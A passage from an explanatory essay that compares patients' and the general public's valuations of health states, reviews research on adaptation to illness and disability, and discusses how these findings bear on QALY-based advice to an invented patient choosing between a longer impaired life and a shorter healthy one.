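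Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010), in *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared*, did find a difference. They left out studies in which patients only fill in a questionnaire and researchers look up the public's values in a table. Such studies don't interview members of the public, so pooling several of them counts the same old survey repeatedly. In the remaining 30 studies, patients' values were higher by 0.20 standard deviations, which is a small difference. If values in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would give a higher value than a randomly chosen non-patient about 56% of the time.

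The gap in utility between patients and non-patients was 0.05 with the time trade-off and 0.04 with the visual analogue scale. With the standard gamble it was 0.01, which could easily be chance. Peeters and Stiggelbout suspect that dislike of risk pushes both groups' answers to the gamble towards the top of the scale, leaving little room for them to differ. Some of the non-patients were health professionals or proxies, whose values were about the same as patients'. Patients' values were 0.27 standard deviations higher than those of the general public alone.

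Whether patients valued a described state of health or their own health mattered most. The table below applies each time trade-off gap to the invented patient from earlier, who must choose between 6 years with an impairment (option A) and 4.5 years in full health (option B). It assumes that the public gives life with the impairment a utility of 0.65.

| Time trade-off studies | Estimates | Average gap | 0.65 becomes | Option A is worth | Advice |
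|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 4.20 QALYs | B |
| Both groups value a description | 22 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 4.02 QALYs | B |
| Patients value their own health | 3 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 5.34 QALYs | A |

Only the own-health gap moves the utility past the break-even weight of 0.75. With the described-state gap, patients' and the public's values would lead to different advice only if option A offered between about 6.7 and 6.9 years, a range of roughly ten weeks. With the own-health gap, the range is nearly two years.

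The gap for patients' own health matters most in practice but has the least evidence behind it, with only three estimates. Two judges sorted the studies into own-health and described-state groups, and they initially disagreed about three of their 30 ratings, partly because some studies were badly reported. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and Peeters and Stiggelbout say they cannot claim implications from it. Dolders and colleagues found no gap for own health, although Peeters and Stiggelbout think that repeated use of the same respondents may have distorted that result. The evidence suggests that patients and the public differ little on average when both value descriptions, and that patients probably value their own health more highly, by an amount that has not been established.

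A Dutch experiment suggests that descriptions may not always remove the gap either. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, asked 48 people with cancer, 27 with rheumatoid arthritis and 212 members of the public to judge the same 17 described states. Each patient's own state was also included, without the patient knowing. Everyone ranked the states from best to worst, placed them on a visual analogue scale, and then valued them by time trade-off. The groups largely agreed in the ranking and on the scale, but patients gave higher values to almost every state in the time trade-off.

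Krabbe and colleagues conclude that patients and healthy people judge health alike when the method is sound, and they blame the time trade-off for the difference between the groups. But the time trade-off was the only one of the three tasks in which people had to give up years of life. The patients may have agreed with the public about how bad each state was but been less willing to give up time for relief. They were about 20 years older on average, and the cancer patients had been diagnosed only weeks before. A difference that appears only when years are at stake is the one that matters for advice on choosing between length and quality of life.

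### Patients who give lower values

Patients do not always give health states higher values than the public does. In a Singapore study, *Comparison of health state values derived from patients and individuals* (2017), Gandhi, Tan and colleagues asked 157 people with heart disease, 169 with cancer and 169 members of the public to value ten described states by composite time trade-off. On average, the heart patients' values were 0.11 lower than the public's. The cancer patients' values were 0.06 lower, which could be due to chance. Adjusting for social and demographic characteristics removed most of the difference, except that heart patients then valued mild states 0.08 higher than the public did.

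In a British study of dementia, adjustment made no such difference. For *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, Rowen, Mulhern and colleagues (2015) asked 71 people with mild dementia and 78 members of the public to value the same eight states, without telling the public that the survey was about dementia. The states described mood, worry about memory, worry about making oneself understood, frustration and loneliness. Patients gave all eight lower values than the public did, by 0.13 to 0.27. They put the worst state at −0.02, about as bad as being dead, whereas the public put it at 0.19. A separate group of carers also gave lower values than the public.

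Interviewers doubted whether about one patient in eight had understood the task, but excluding those patients barely changed the results. The public also ranked the states before valuing them, a step the researchers skipped for people with memory problems, which might explain some of the gap. The direction of the gap is still worth noting because Peeters and Stiggelbout excluded studies of mental health states, so their finding that patients give higher values may not hold for illnesses that affect the mind.

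A large Chinese study of cancer patients found a difference in the same direction. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Quality of life utility-Core 10 dimensions (QLU-C10D) scores*, used a discrete choice experiment with 659 patients to build a value set for a cancer questionnaire, and compared it with one from the Chinese public. The worst state scored −0.092 in the patients' value set and 0.083 in the public's, so patients considered it slightly worse than being dead and the public slightly better. The mean score was also lower with the patients' values (0.656) than with the public's (0.738).

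Patients and the public may also disagree about which problems are worst. Mott, Hussain and colleagues surveyed 212 people with acute leukaemia and 511 members of the public in five Western countries for their 2025 conference paper, *Investigating the Importance of EQ-5D Domains and Two Bolt-on Items*. Respondents saw descriptions of health and picked the best and worst feature of each. Both groups cared most about pain, which accounted for 21.4% of the total importance among patients and 18.5% among the public. Patients gave relatively more weight than the public to anxiety and depression, and less to mobility and self-care.

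There are signs of the same thing in Krabbe's data. On the visual analogue scale, "some problems" with walking lowered the public's values by 0.13, the cancer patients' by 0.09 and the arthritis patients' by 0.06. Most of the arthritis patients had trouble walking themselves. So no single correction can turn the public's values into patients' values. If the invented patient's impairment were a limp, the public's weight would probably be too low for people like those in the leukaemia survey, but it might well be too high if the impairment were chronic anxiety.

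### Sweden's own-health values

*Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?* (Elliott and Tsuchiya, 2022) describes Sweden's benefits agency, which prefers weights from people who have the condition, as a proponent of *experience-based* valuation. Researchers can get such values without recruiting patients disease by disease. They survey a general sample, as Burström and colleagues did in Sweden in 2014, and ask each person to value only their own current health, so nobody has to imagine being in another state. People whose answers place them in health state 21221 supply the value for that state.

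This method typically gives a health state a higher utility than asking the public to imagine it. If the gap for the invented patient's impairment were near 0.24, a program using Swedish-style values would recommend option A and one using NICE's approach would recommend option B.

Own-health surveys can only produce values for health states that enough respondents are in, and few people in the worst states answer surveys. A Swedish-style table therefore has the least evidence about the worst states, where the stakes are often highest. In the English data that Cheng and colleagues used, 45% of adults reported no problems, and only 24 of the 7,169 had severe or extreme problems on all five questions. The survey also left out people living in institutions such as care homes.

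Each respondent values only one state, so comparing two rows of the table means comparing two different groups of people. Suppose people with severe pain are older on average than people with slight pain, and older people are less willing to give up years. The table would then understate how much worse severe pain is. When members of the public value described states, each person values several, so her age affects all of her answers.

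### Why the answers differ

People adapt to illness, which could explain part of the gap between the values people give their own health and the values people give health states described to them. But patients and the public could give different answers even if nobody adapted.

One reason patients and others differ is that the descriptions give little detail. "I have severe pain or discomfort" leaves out where the pain is, how often it comes and whether tablets help. Patients can fill in these details from memory, while other people have to guess. Peeters and Stiggelbout's results offer weak support for this. Patients and others differed by 0.18 standard deviations when the description named the illness and by 0.46 when it didn't, though the second figure rests on only three estimates.

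If thin descriptions fully explained why patients and the public answer differently, patients would just be better informed, and that would be a strong reason to prefer their answers. Elliott and Tsuchiya tried to test whether patients also want different things. They reasoned that someone with severe depression knows more than most people about depression but not about pain, so if she values pain differently, her preferences must differ too.

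Elliott and Tsuchiya analysed the choices of 802 British adults between lives of various lengths in various states of health. They matched people who reported serious pain, or serious anxiety or depression, with others of similar age, sex, marital status and education. Neither group valued its own health problem differently from its matches. But people with serious anxiety or depression considered pain worse than their matches did, which Elliott and Tsuchiya take as a sign of different preferences.

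The test is clever, but the matching did not account for other health problems. People with serious depression may well have more pain than average, in which case they do know more about it. The study is better as an argument about what to look for than as proof. If patients' preferences really do differ, using a table of patients' values favours one group's opinions over another's, and patients' better information is not enough to justify that.

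Another explanation is the *focusing illusion*. Someone who imagines losing the use of her legs thinks about stairs and walks, because those would change, and tends not to think about breakfast, friends, work or television, which would go on much as before. People who live with a disability spend most of the day on things other than the disability. This would explain why the public subtracts more for mobility problems than patients do, since trouble with walking is easy to picture. It doesn't fit the dementia results, where the public gave the higher values. The comparisons described here also can't separate the effect of the focusing illusion from that of thin descriptions, because a description that lists only problems leads people to think only about problems.

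A third possibility is that patients and healthy people agree about a condition but use the rating scale differently. Lacey and colleagues tested this by surveying 159 patients with lung disease by post and 196 people without it who were waiting for jury service in Philadelphia. Participants rated the quality of life of people described in short scenarios, from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health).

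Among participants who saw only one scenario, healthy people gave an average of 55 to someone who gets short of breath only during heavy exercise, such as jogging three blocks. The researchers note that this person is probably fitter than most Americans. Healthy people gave 39, only 16 points lower, to someone who is short of breath just sitting in a chair. Patients gave the same two people 70 and 42, a difference of 29 points.

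Other participants rated five scenarios together, from mildest to most severe. The difference between the mildest and most severe grew to 45 points for the healthy group and 67 for the patients. The descriptions were the same, so participants must have used the other scenarios to decide what the numbers meant. Participants who gave a recreational jogger's life a rating of 55 presumably did not believe, on reflection, that it was halfway to death.

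Lacey and colleagues explain the difference between the two groups with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes by their distance from where they are now, and that each further step away matters less. To a healthy person, both lung conditions are losses and the first step down matters most, so the difference between the mild and severe cases seems small. Most of the patients were in health somewhere between the two, so the mild case was a gain for them and the severe one a loss, which made the difference seem large.

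The same pattern appears in studies that used trade-offs and choices. The heart patients in Singapore saw a larger difference between better and worse states than the public did. The Chinese cancer patients' table covers a wider range than the public's, and so do the dementia patients' values. If patients generally spread health states further apart, they may value mild states more highly than the public does and severe states less highly. The average gap would then depend on which states a researcher includes, which might partly explain why the meta-analyses found so much variation between studies. A table of the public's values could also understate how much patients value a treatment that moves them from a severe state to a mild one, as Gandhi and colleagues warn for heart disease.

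A person's scale can also change over time. Researchers call this *recalibration*, a form of *response shift*. After a year of illness, someone may rate her health 70 out of 100 because her idea of 100 has changed. This affects the time trade-off less than a rating, because ten years is the same length of time for everybody. But respondents still have to imagine full health, and Rowen and colleagues suggest that long-term patients may no longer be able to. A woman who has forgotten what life without pain was like might give up little time to regain it, so her high utility would reflect forgetting as much as contentment.

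Peeters and Stiggelbout think the loss aversion discussed earlier may be why patients' values differed more from other people's when patients were valuing their own health.

### The people behind an average

Every figure so far is an average, and the averages hide a lot of disagreement within each group. One of the states in the dementia study describes someone who is cheerful a lot and not lonely, worries a little about memory and about making herself understood, and feels frustrated quite a bit. The public's median value for this state was 1, meaning that at least half the respondents would have given up no time to avoid it. The rest would have given up enough to bring the average down to 0.894, which is equivalent to everyone giving up about one year in ten.

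In a worse state, the person is cheerful only a little, worries a little about memory, feels frustrated a lot and is lonely quite a bit. The public's average weight for this state was 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.30, which is larger than any of the average gaps between patients and the public described above. Patients disagreed even more, with a standard deviation of 0.40. A value set leaves out this variation because it gives only one number for each code. If the invented patient's impairment had the same average and spread as the public's answers, a program using the average would recommend option B to everyone, because 0.67 is below the break-even weight of 0.75. But if the answers followed a bell curve, about four in ten of the people behind that average would be above 0.75 and would want option A.

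## What happens to people's valuations as they live with illness

The surveys described so far compared different people at a single moment, so they can't show whether patients value a condition more highly because they have got used to it or because they differed from other people to begin with. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Most who have done so measured how satisfied or cheerful people were, not how much life they would give up to be well. *Adaptation* is the full or partial recovery of wellbeing as a person gets used to an illness or disability. Someone could adapt completely, becoming as cheerful as before, and still be willing to give up years of life for a cure.

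### Life satisfaction before and after a disability

In the British Household Panel Survey, the same adults rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 each year. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) used it in *Does Happiness Adapt?* to study people who became too sick or disabled to work. Among the 61 who answered for at least five years in a row, average satisfaction was about 4.8 in the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year they first reported it and 4.1 two years later, so they regained a little over a third of what they had lost. People disabled by an accident lost nearly two points and regained slightly more than half of that, but this group was tiny.

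Because these averages are imprecise, Oswald and Powdthavee also used the whole panel to fit a fixed-effects model, which compares each person's satisfaction across years. They classed a disability as moderate if the person couldn't work but could still do housework, climb stairs, dress and walk for ten minutes. Moderate disability lowered satisfaction by 0.41 points at first and by 0.20 points after three years, so people recovered about half of the loss. For severe disability, which rules out at least one of those activities, the loss shrank from 0.60 to 0.41, a recovery of about a third. Among people who answered the survey every year, the estimated recovery was higher, at more than 60% for severe disability.

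Oswald and Powdthavee report that the psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same data and concluded that people essentially do not adapt to disability. Peeters reports that Lucas found life satisfaction was as low seven years after the disability began as in the first year.

The disagreement seems to come from the statistical methods. Oswald and Powdthavee think Lucas's method was closer to a random-effects model, which also uses differences between people. When they fitted one themselves, the recovery disappeared, with severe disability lowering satisfaction by 0.96 points at first and 1.06 after three years. Comparing people is risky here because those who become disabled tend to be less satisfied beforehand. The 61 people started at 4.8, while people who never reported a disability averaged about 5.3. If people with long-lasting disabilities were the least satisfied to begin with, their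 low scores could hide a real recovery.

That is a reason to prefer the fixed-effects results, although Oswald and Powdthavee say they are not certain why the two analyses differ. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* also warns that studies like theirs may overstate adaptation, because people change how they use the scale. Partial recovery seems the best guess for disabilities in general, with a wide margin of error.

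### Moods through the day

To answer a yearly question about life satisfaction, people have to sum up their lives, and patients may claim to be more satisfied than they are. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) instead sampled moods as they happened. They gave handheld computers to 49 people with kidney failure and to 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. The patients spent about three hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that filtered their blood. For a week, the computers beeped at random times through the day, and participants rated their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

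The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Riis and colleagues then asked each group to imagine the other's life. Healthy people predicted that their average mood on dialysis would be −0.38, so they expected to feel bad more than good. Patients predicted that if they had never had kidney trouble, their average would be 1.16, well above the healthy people's actual average.

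Each group also estimated its mood in a typical week. Compared with those estimates, healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.05 points and patients believed it had lowered theirs by 0.55, while the measured gap was 0.13. Patients were much more accurate than healthy people, but they too apparently overestimated by a good deal how much illness had reduced their happiness.

Only about a third of the patients the researchers approached agreed to take part. Those who refused but filled in a short questionnaire reported a similar average mood, 0.74, so the volunteers were probably not unusually cheerful. Nobody measured the patients' moods before their kidneys failed, which is a more serious limitation. The researchers infer adaptation from the similarity between the two groups, and their study had only an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.23 points.

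### Valuations of one's own health

Peeters asked people with recent spinal cord injuries about their feelings and, at three points in time, had them value both their own health and a described health state. Their time trade-off values for their own health changed more than their growing independence could explain, and the change was partly related to how well they felt they had adjusted. Their values for the described state did not change.

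Getting used to an injury therefore seems to change how much life a person would give up to escape it, but not how they judge health states in general. This fits the earlier finding that patients differ most from the public when they value their own health. But the evidence isn't strong. On the visual analogue scale, patients' values for their own health did not change once Peeters adjusted for independence.

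For *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had been given a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag) and 567 members of the public. Surgeons had since reversed the colostomies of 100 of the patients. In a time trade-off, these former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public did. Both groups of patients had lived with a colostomy, so living with a condition does not seem to be enough to teach people what it is worth.

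*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) reports that the median current colostomy patient would give up 18 months out of 120 to be rid of the colostomy, a utility of 0.85. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, discussing the same study in his lecture *QALYs versus Experience* (2008), puts the loss of utility among former patients at twice the loss among current ones, which would mean a utility of roughly 0.70. If the invented patient's impairment were a colostomy, option A (6 years with the impairment) would be better by the current patients' figure, and option B (4.5 years in full health) would be better by the former patients' figure.

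The former patients may have differed from the current ones, since people who hated their colostomy most could have been the keenest to have it reversed. Smith and colleagues suspect that former patients misremember, reconstructing the past from a theory about how a colostomy must have affected them. Kahneman explains the difference with prospect theory, since a colostomy looks like a loss to someone who no longer has one. He adds that current patients make the opposite mistake and remember their earlier lives as happier than they probably were.

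Other research supports the idea that people remember suffering inaccurately. Kahneman describes two men who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy (a bowel examination). One examination lasted 8 minutes and the other 22, and the longer one involved more pain in total. Yet the man who had the shorter examination remembered it as worse, because it ended at a very painful moment. The average of the worst pain and the final pain predicts such memories well, while the length of the experience hardly affects them. If people remember illness in the same way, a former patient's rating of an illness is a poor measure of quality of life to multiply by years.

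### Conditions that may not get easier

Studies of adaptation often use dialysis patients and people with colostomies as examples, which may give too optimistic an impression of how well people adapt to illness. The Office of Health Economics describes a study in which people with diabetes, asthma or migraine reported better health the longer they had had the diagnosis, but people with depression or cancer did not. Cancer often gets worse over time, which could offset any adaptation. Depression lowers mood directly, so it may impair a person's ability to recover emotionally.

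Chronic pain may be another exception. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, asked 2,656 Americans to value a description of mild or severe chronic pain by time trade-off. People in severe pain gave lower values to both descriptions than people with no pain did. The researchers had predicted this because they thought healthy people underestimate how bad a condition is when it has no outward sign.

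This survey took place at one time and used described states, so it doesn't show that people in pain fail to adapt. Its results also conflict with Elliott and Tsuchiya's British study, in which people with serious pain valued pain much as similar people without it did. But together with the low values that people with dementia gave in the survey described earlier, the results are enough to rule out a general upward correction for adaptation. A model that told every newly diagnosed patient she would get used to her condition would mislead some of those who were going to suffer most.

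### Reminding people that they would adapt

If healthy people undervalue life with a disability because they forget that people adapt, reminding them should raise their ratings. To test this, Loewenstein, Ubel and their collaborators developed an exercise in which participants recalled good and bad events in their own lives, then considered whether their feelings had faded and whether the lasting effect was larger or smaller than they would have predicted. Afterwards, participants gave higher ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, to the quality of life of someone with paraplegia or a below-the-knee amputation.

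The exercise also affected answers to a *person trade-off*, according to Peeters. In this method, respondents judge how many people with one condition a health service would have to help to do as much good as helping a given number with another. Members of the public who had done the exercise valued life with a disability more highly than those who had not.

In a later experiment, participants said what they themselves would give up to avoid paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain, using either the time trade-off or the standard gamble. Half of them did the adaptation exercise first, but it made no significant difference to either measure for any of the four conditions. Apparently, people who have thought about adaptation expect to be happier with a disability than they had assumed, but would still give up about as many years of life, or accept about as great a risk of death,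 to avoid it.

The exercise may have been too brief to shift a strong aversion, and "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a small difference. Still, the results count against the view that the public's low valuations are only a failure to predict happiness.

### Feeling well and wanting to be well

Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, distinguish two meanings of utility. *Decision utility* is how much a person wants an outcome, which researchers infer from the person's choices. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels to live through. The time trade-off and the standard gamble measure decision utility. Dolan and Kahneman argue that decision utility is unlikely to reveal much about experience, and that economists should look for ways to measure experience itself.

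In his lecture, Kahneman says more bluntly that a healthy person who does a time trade-off about blindness is in effect answering the question "How afraid are you?" The dialysis study supports him, because healthy people feared that on dialysis they would be in a bad mood most of the time, but the patients were not.

Experienced utility, however, leads to conclusions that patients themselves don't accept. Loewenstein and Ubel cite research from 1976 in which many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for normal kidneys, which implies a utility below 0.5. Treatment may have been harsher then than when Riis and colleagues sampled moods. But Dolan notes in *Thinking about it* that people are often willing to give up a lot of life expectancy to escape conditions to which they seem largely to adapt.

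A mood score also has to be converted before anyone can weigh it against years, because no point on the scale represents being dead. If a neutral mood, 0, is no better than being dead, dividing the patients' average mood by the healthy people's (0.70/0.83) gives dialysis a utility of 0.84. If only a constantly very unpleasant mood, −2, is as bad as being dead, adding 2 to both averages gives 2.70/2.83, or 0.95. Both utilities are above the invented patient's break-even weight of 0.75, so option A would be better for a condition like hers, while a patient who would trade away half her years should choose option B.

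Patients may be making a mistake when they offer to give up so much. The dialysis patients estimated their mood at 0.61 in a typical week and at 1.16 had they never been ill. On the same assumption about neutral moods, these estimates give a utility of 0.53. A patient who believed them could reasonably give up almost half her life for a cure, and would then discover that she was only slightly happier. The adaptation exercises are evidence against this explanation, because correcting people's forecasts of happiness did not change their trade-offs. But the participants were members of the public, and patients might respond differently.

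Another explanation, from Loewenstein and Ubel, is that people want more from life than good moods. They want to be able to do things, including things they may never get round to, and they want their lives to have some meaning and shape. In one experiment they describe, participants compared a patient who died at 70 after a month in intensive care with one whose final month there was better in some way, for example because of less pain or better support for the family. Participants chose how much shorter the second patient's life could be for the two lives to seem equally good overall. The median participant gave up more than seven months of life for one such improvement.

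Adding up monthly utilities cannot easily produce that answer. If a month in full health is worth 1, improving the last month would have to raise its value by more than 7, so the bad month would have to be worth less than −6. The lowest value the composite time trade-off allows is −1. Participants seem to have been judging how a whole life ended, which neither a week of mood reports nor the QALY formula can represent.

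A medical AI should therefore not treat patients' moods as a more accurate *w*. Moods are good evidence of how a condition feels, which a patient may badly misjudge, but she should still decide how much that feeling counts against everything else she wants.

### Good and bad reasons for contentment

Even if a patient's valuation has genuinely risen, some reasons for the rise may deserve more respect than others. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002), in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, broke adaptation into its elements to see which make patients' ratings morally suspect. Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, lists the main elements. Learning new skills, switching to activities that suit one's abilities and adopting new goals support using patients' values. Denial, forgetting what full health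 was like and lowering one's expectations count against using them.

A woman who has lost a leg might put the utility of her life at 0.85 because she walks well on an artificial leg and has taken up swimming, or because she has stopped expecting much from life. In the first case her life has improved since the amputation, while in the second she may only have stopped noticing what is wrong with it. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* makes a related argument against comparing adaptation to the dulling of a sensation, because judgement, coping strategies and a person's surroundings also play a part. For example, someone may be content because a building has a ramp.

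The distinction is hard to apply. Peeters gives the example of a person with arthritis who can no longer play football and finds fulfilment in watching it. That could be described as a new goal or a lowered expectation. A time trade-off can't distinguish between the two, and the person may not be able to either.

Philosophers have a more general worry about *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what is available. The standard example is the happy slave, whose contentment does not justify slavery. If patients are like that, their high valuations are not evidence that their condition is mild. According to Brazier, Menzel and colleagues reply that philosophers developed most of these arguments outside health care and that many have little relevance to it. Brazier adds that adapting to a condition doesn't mean preferring it to full health. The colostomy patients,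 for example, were about as cheerful as anyone else but would still have given up 18 months out of 120 to be rid of the colostomy.

Forgetting what full health was like matters only if one of the options would restore it, as option B does for the invented patient. If both treatments would leave the woman with one leg, she doesn't need to remember exactly what having two was like to choose between them.

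In *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, Stolk and van Nooten (2005) think patients' valuations are too unstable to rely on. A patient with no hope of recovery may rate her health highly, but if a treatment becomes available, she will notice what she could regain and lower her rating. They also object that happiness leaves out lost opportunities. Someone who manages incontinence with enemas and a strict diet may be perfectly content, but she can't spend the time this takes on anything else.

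Both objections are about dividing a health budget, where Stolk and van Nooten prefer society's values. They apply differently to advice for one person. She can take her own lost opportunities into account, and if her valuation depends on whether a cure is on offer, she should be asked for it when she has the actual options in front of her, not at a routine check-up a year earlier.

Menzel and colleagues conclude that neither patients' values nor those of people imagining the condition should be used alone. In their view, any members of the public who do the valuing must clearly understand how patients rate the same state and that adaptation often influences those ratings.

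### When the choice changes the person choosing

Some illnesses may change what patients care about, as well as correct their forecasts. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it does this and also teaches people something they could not have learned without it. Havi Carel, Ian James Kidd and Richard Pettigrew have applied the idea to illness. A keen climber who becomes paralysed may find after two years that she cares much less about mountains and much more about her friends. Her earlier valuation rested on wants she no longer has, so it was not a mistake about how happy she would later be.

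Loewenstein and Ubel point out that measuring welfare by preferences is difficult in such cases, because it requires favouring one set of preferences over another. They doubt that people would accept experienced utility as the standard instead, even though it seems neutral. A wine connoisseur may get less pleasure from a typical glass than a beginner does, yet most connoisseurs would refuse to go back to a beginner's palate.

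The colostomy study also suggests that a patient's later valuation depends on the treatment she chooses. A patient who keeps her colostomy will probably come to value life with it at around 0.85, while one who has it reversed will probably look back and value it nearer 0.70. If the break-even weight is 0.75, each would later say that she had chosen well, so asking a patient what she will think in a year would not settle the choice.

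### Advising a newly diagnosed patient

Suppose the invented patient learned of her impairment last week and puts its utility at 0.65. An adviser who acts on that answer recommends option B. The adviser thereby respects the patient as she is now, the only person entitled to decide, and doesn't have to guess about her future. But if her answer mostly expresses fear, she may be giving up a year and a half of life that she would have come to enjoy.

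An adviser could instead use a forecast. Suppose she loses 0.35 of a year's value to the impairment in the first year, and from the second year recovers some of that loss, as people in the panel studies recovered some of their life satisfaction.

| Share of the loss recovered | Utility in years two to six | Option A is worth | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 3.90 QALYs | B |
| 30% | 0.755 | 4.43 QALYs | B |
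| 50% | 0.825 | 4.78 QALYs | A |

The advice changes at a recovery of about 34%, which lies between Oswald and Powdthavee's estimates for severe and moderate disability. If Lucas is right, she should choose option B whatever the severity. Her treatment would therefore depend on a dispute about statistical models. The calculation also assumes that utility rises in step with satisfaction, which the colostomy and dialysis results give good reason to doubt. Even an accurate average would not show whether she would adapt. The adviser would also be overruling a competent adult in favour of someone who doesn't exist yet and never will if she takes option B.

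It is better to tell her what others came to feel and ask her again. She should hear how people with her condition rate their lives and moods, if anyone has measured this, and how much of their remaining life they would still give up to be well. Giving her only the encouraging ratings would steer her towards the longer life. If she has chronic pain or depression, she should also hear that the evidence that people adapt is weaker.

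The adviser should find out what someone expects before trying to correct it, because newly ill people don't always expect the worst. Peeters studied patients with new amputations or colostomies. They predicted a significant improvement in their wellbeing, functioning and general health, but later reported little. A healthy person imagining an amputation probably needs to hear that people cope better than she thinks, while a patient a few weeks after the operation may need to hear that progress could be slower than she hopes.

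Her answer may well stay at 0.65, as the later adaptation experiment suggests. The conversation would still be useful, because an adviser can act with more confidence on a valuation she has kept after hearing the relevant facts. If her answer rises to 0.80, she will have changed her mind herself, without anyone having to predict the change.

If the treatment can safely wait, she should also have the chance to answer after living with the impairment for some months, since the patients with spinal injuries changed their valuations over time. An AI system that records what patients want should store the date of each answer and the options the patient was considering, and ask again before relying on an old answer. She might change her mind, which is also a reason to prefer a treatment she can reverse. The QALY totals for options A and B do not account for reversibility.

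## Disability-rights objections and the tests made of them

A newly diagnosed patient can learn from others how life with her condition may turn out, but someone who has used a wheelchair for twenty years already knows. If she then develops cancer, her doctor or an AI model may assign a low utility to her remaining years because of her disability and advise her accordingly. Disability-rights advocates have opposed such calculations for decades, mostly in disputes about health budgets, but many of their objections also apply to advice for individual patients.

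### Disabled people and clinicians rate the same lives

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. People who rated their lives well and people who rated them badly gave similar reasons, based on whether they had a balance between body, mind and spirit and harmonious relations with other people and their surroundings.

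The interviews suggest that a diagnosis is a poor guide to how someone's life is going, but they don't show that disability makes no difference, since almost half of the respondents did not call their quality of life good or excellent. The standard questionnaires may also leave out what matters most. *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment*, a review of studies, reports that young wheelchair users asked to define quality of life talked about achievement, independence and the ability to adapt. The EQ-5D has no question about any of these. The review adds that people born with a disability adapt better than people who acquire one, perhaps because they have no earlier life without it to miss.

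Clinicians are much more pessimistic about life with a severe spinal cord injury than people who have one. In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), Gerhart and colleagues surveyed 233 nurses, technicians and doctors who gave emergency care at three American trauma centres. The 153 who replied imagined having such an injury, and the researchers compared their answers with earlier ones from 128 people who had survived an injury high in the spine.

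| | Emergency staff, imagining the injury | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to be alive | 18% | 92% |
| Average or better quality of life | 17% | 86% |

If they were injured themselves, 22% of the staff would want nothing done to ensure their survival, and another 23% would want only pain relief. Gerhart and Corbet report in a later discussion of the survey that a further 22% would want every possible intervention. Of those who replied, 41% thought resuscitation after severe spinal injury is too aggressive, and 28% thought a patient's future quality of life should influence which interventions to offer.

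The survivors are a selected group, because anyone who died early, perhaps after refusing treatment, could not answer. Selection could account for some of the difference between 18% and 92%, but it would have to be extreme to account for most of it. Emergency staff also meet patients on what may be the worst day of their lives and rarely see them a few years later. Being glad to be alive bears directly on the trade-off between length and quality, since someone who is glad to be alive presumably gives her life a utility above 0.

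For a more recent paper, *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues mailed questionnaires in 2019 to 1,400 doctors across the United States. The doctors worked in seven specialties, most of which treat many disabled patients. The researchers received 714 replies, a weighted response rate of 61%. Asked how the overall quality of life of people with significant disability compares with that of other people, 82.4% of doctors answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse". Lisa Iezzoni told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that she would not expect most doctors to say this about racial or ethnic minorities.

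The 82.4% figure shows how common pessimism is among doctors, but the spinal injury survey is better evidence that clinicians are wrong. The answer "a little worse" may be true on average, since life satisfaction in the British panel study fell when people became disabled and recovered only in part. Iezzoni and colleagues also did not ask disabled people the same question or link the doctors' views to their treatment decisions.

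### Weights from people who misjudge disability

One objection to QALYs is that the weights come from people who don't know what they are judging. Tom Koch makes it in *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers* (2005), a commentary on two papers about why patients and the public disagree. He argues that a physical condition cannot predict how good a life is, because that also depends on age, education, work, family, income and whether the pavements have dropped kerbs. Respondents who have never lived with the condition can only guess at these other factors.

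The surveys of patients and the public only partly support him, because people with dementia or severe pain gave lower values than others did.

A health service could respond by using disabled people's own valuations, but higher weights favour treatments that extend life over treatments that relieve the disability, as with the new British table. Brazier mentions that some deaf people value their state as highly as hearing people value theirs. If deafness has a utility of 1, a treatment that extends a deaf person's life gets full credit, but an implant that restores hearing earns no QALYs. A health service that relied on this figure would have no reason to pay for the implant, even for someone who lost her hearing last year and badly wants it back.

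This is much less of a problem when the AI advises a single patient. If a deaf woman rates her quality of life at 1, the value for full health, she loses nothing when her adviser sees no benefit in a cochlear implant, and her rating doesn't affect the advice anyone else gets.

The questionnaire can also make a disabled person's health look better than it is. *Drug Cost-Effectiveness Assessments Require Standards for Rigor and Inclusion* points out that the EQ-5D asks about "usual activities". A woman whose illness confines her to a few rooms may truthfully report no trouble with her usual activities. Her utility could then be close to the maximum, so a drug that got her out of the house would seem to offer her little benefit.

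### Double jeopardy

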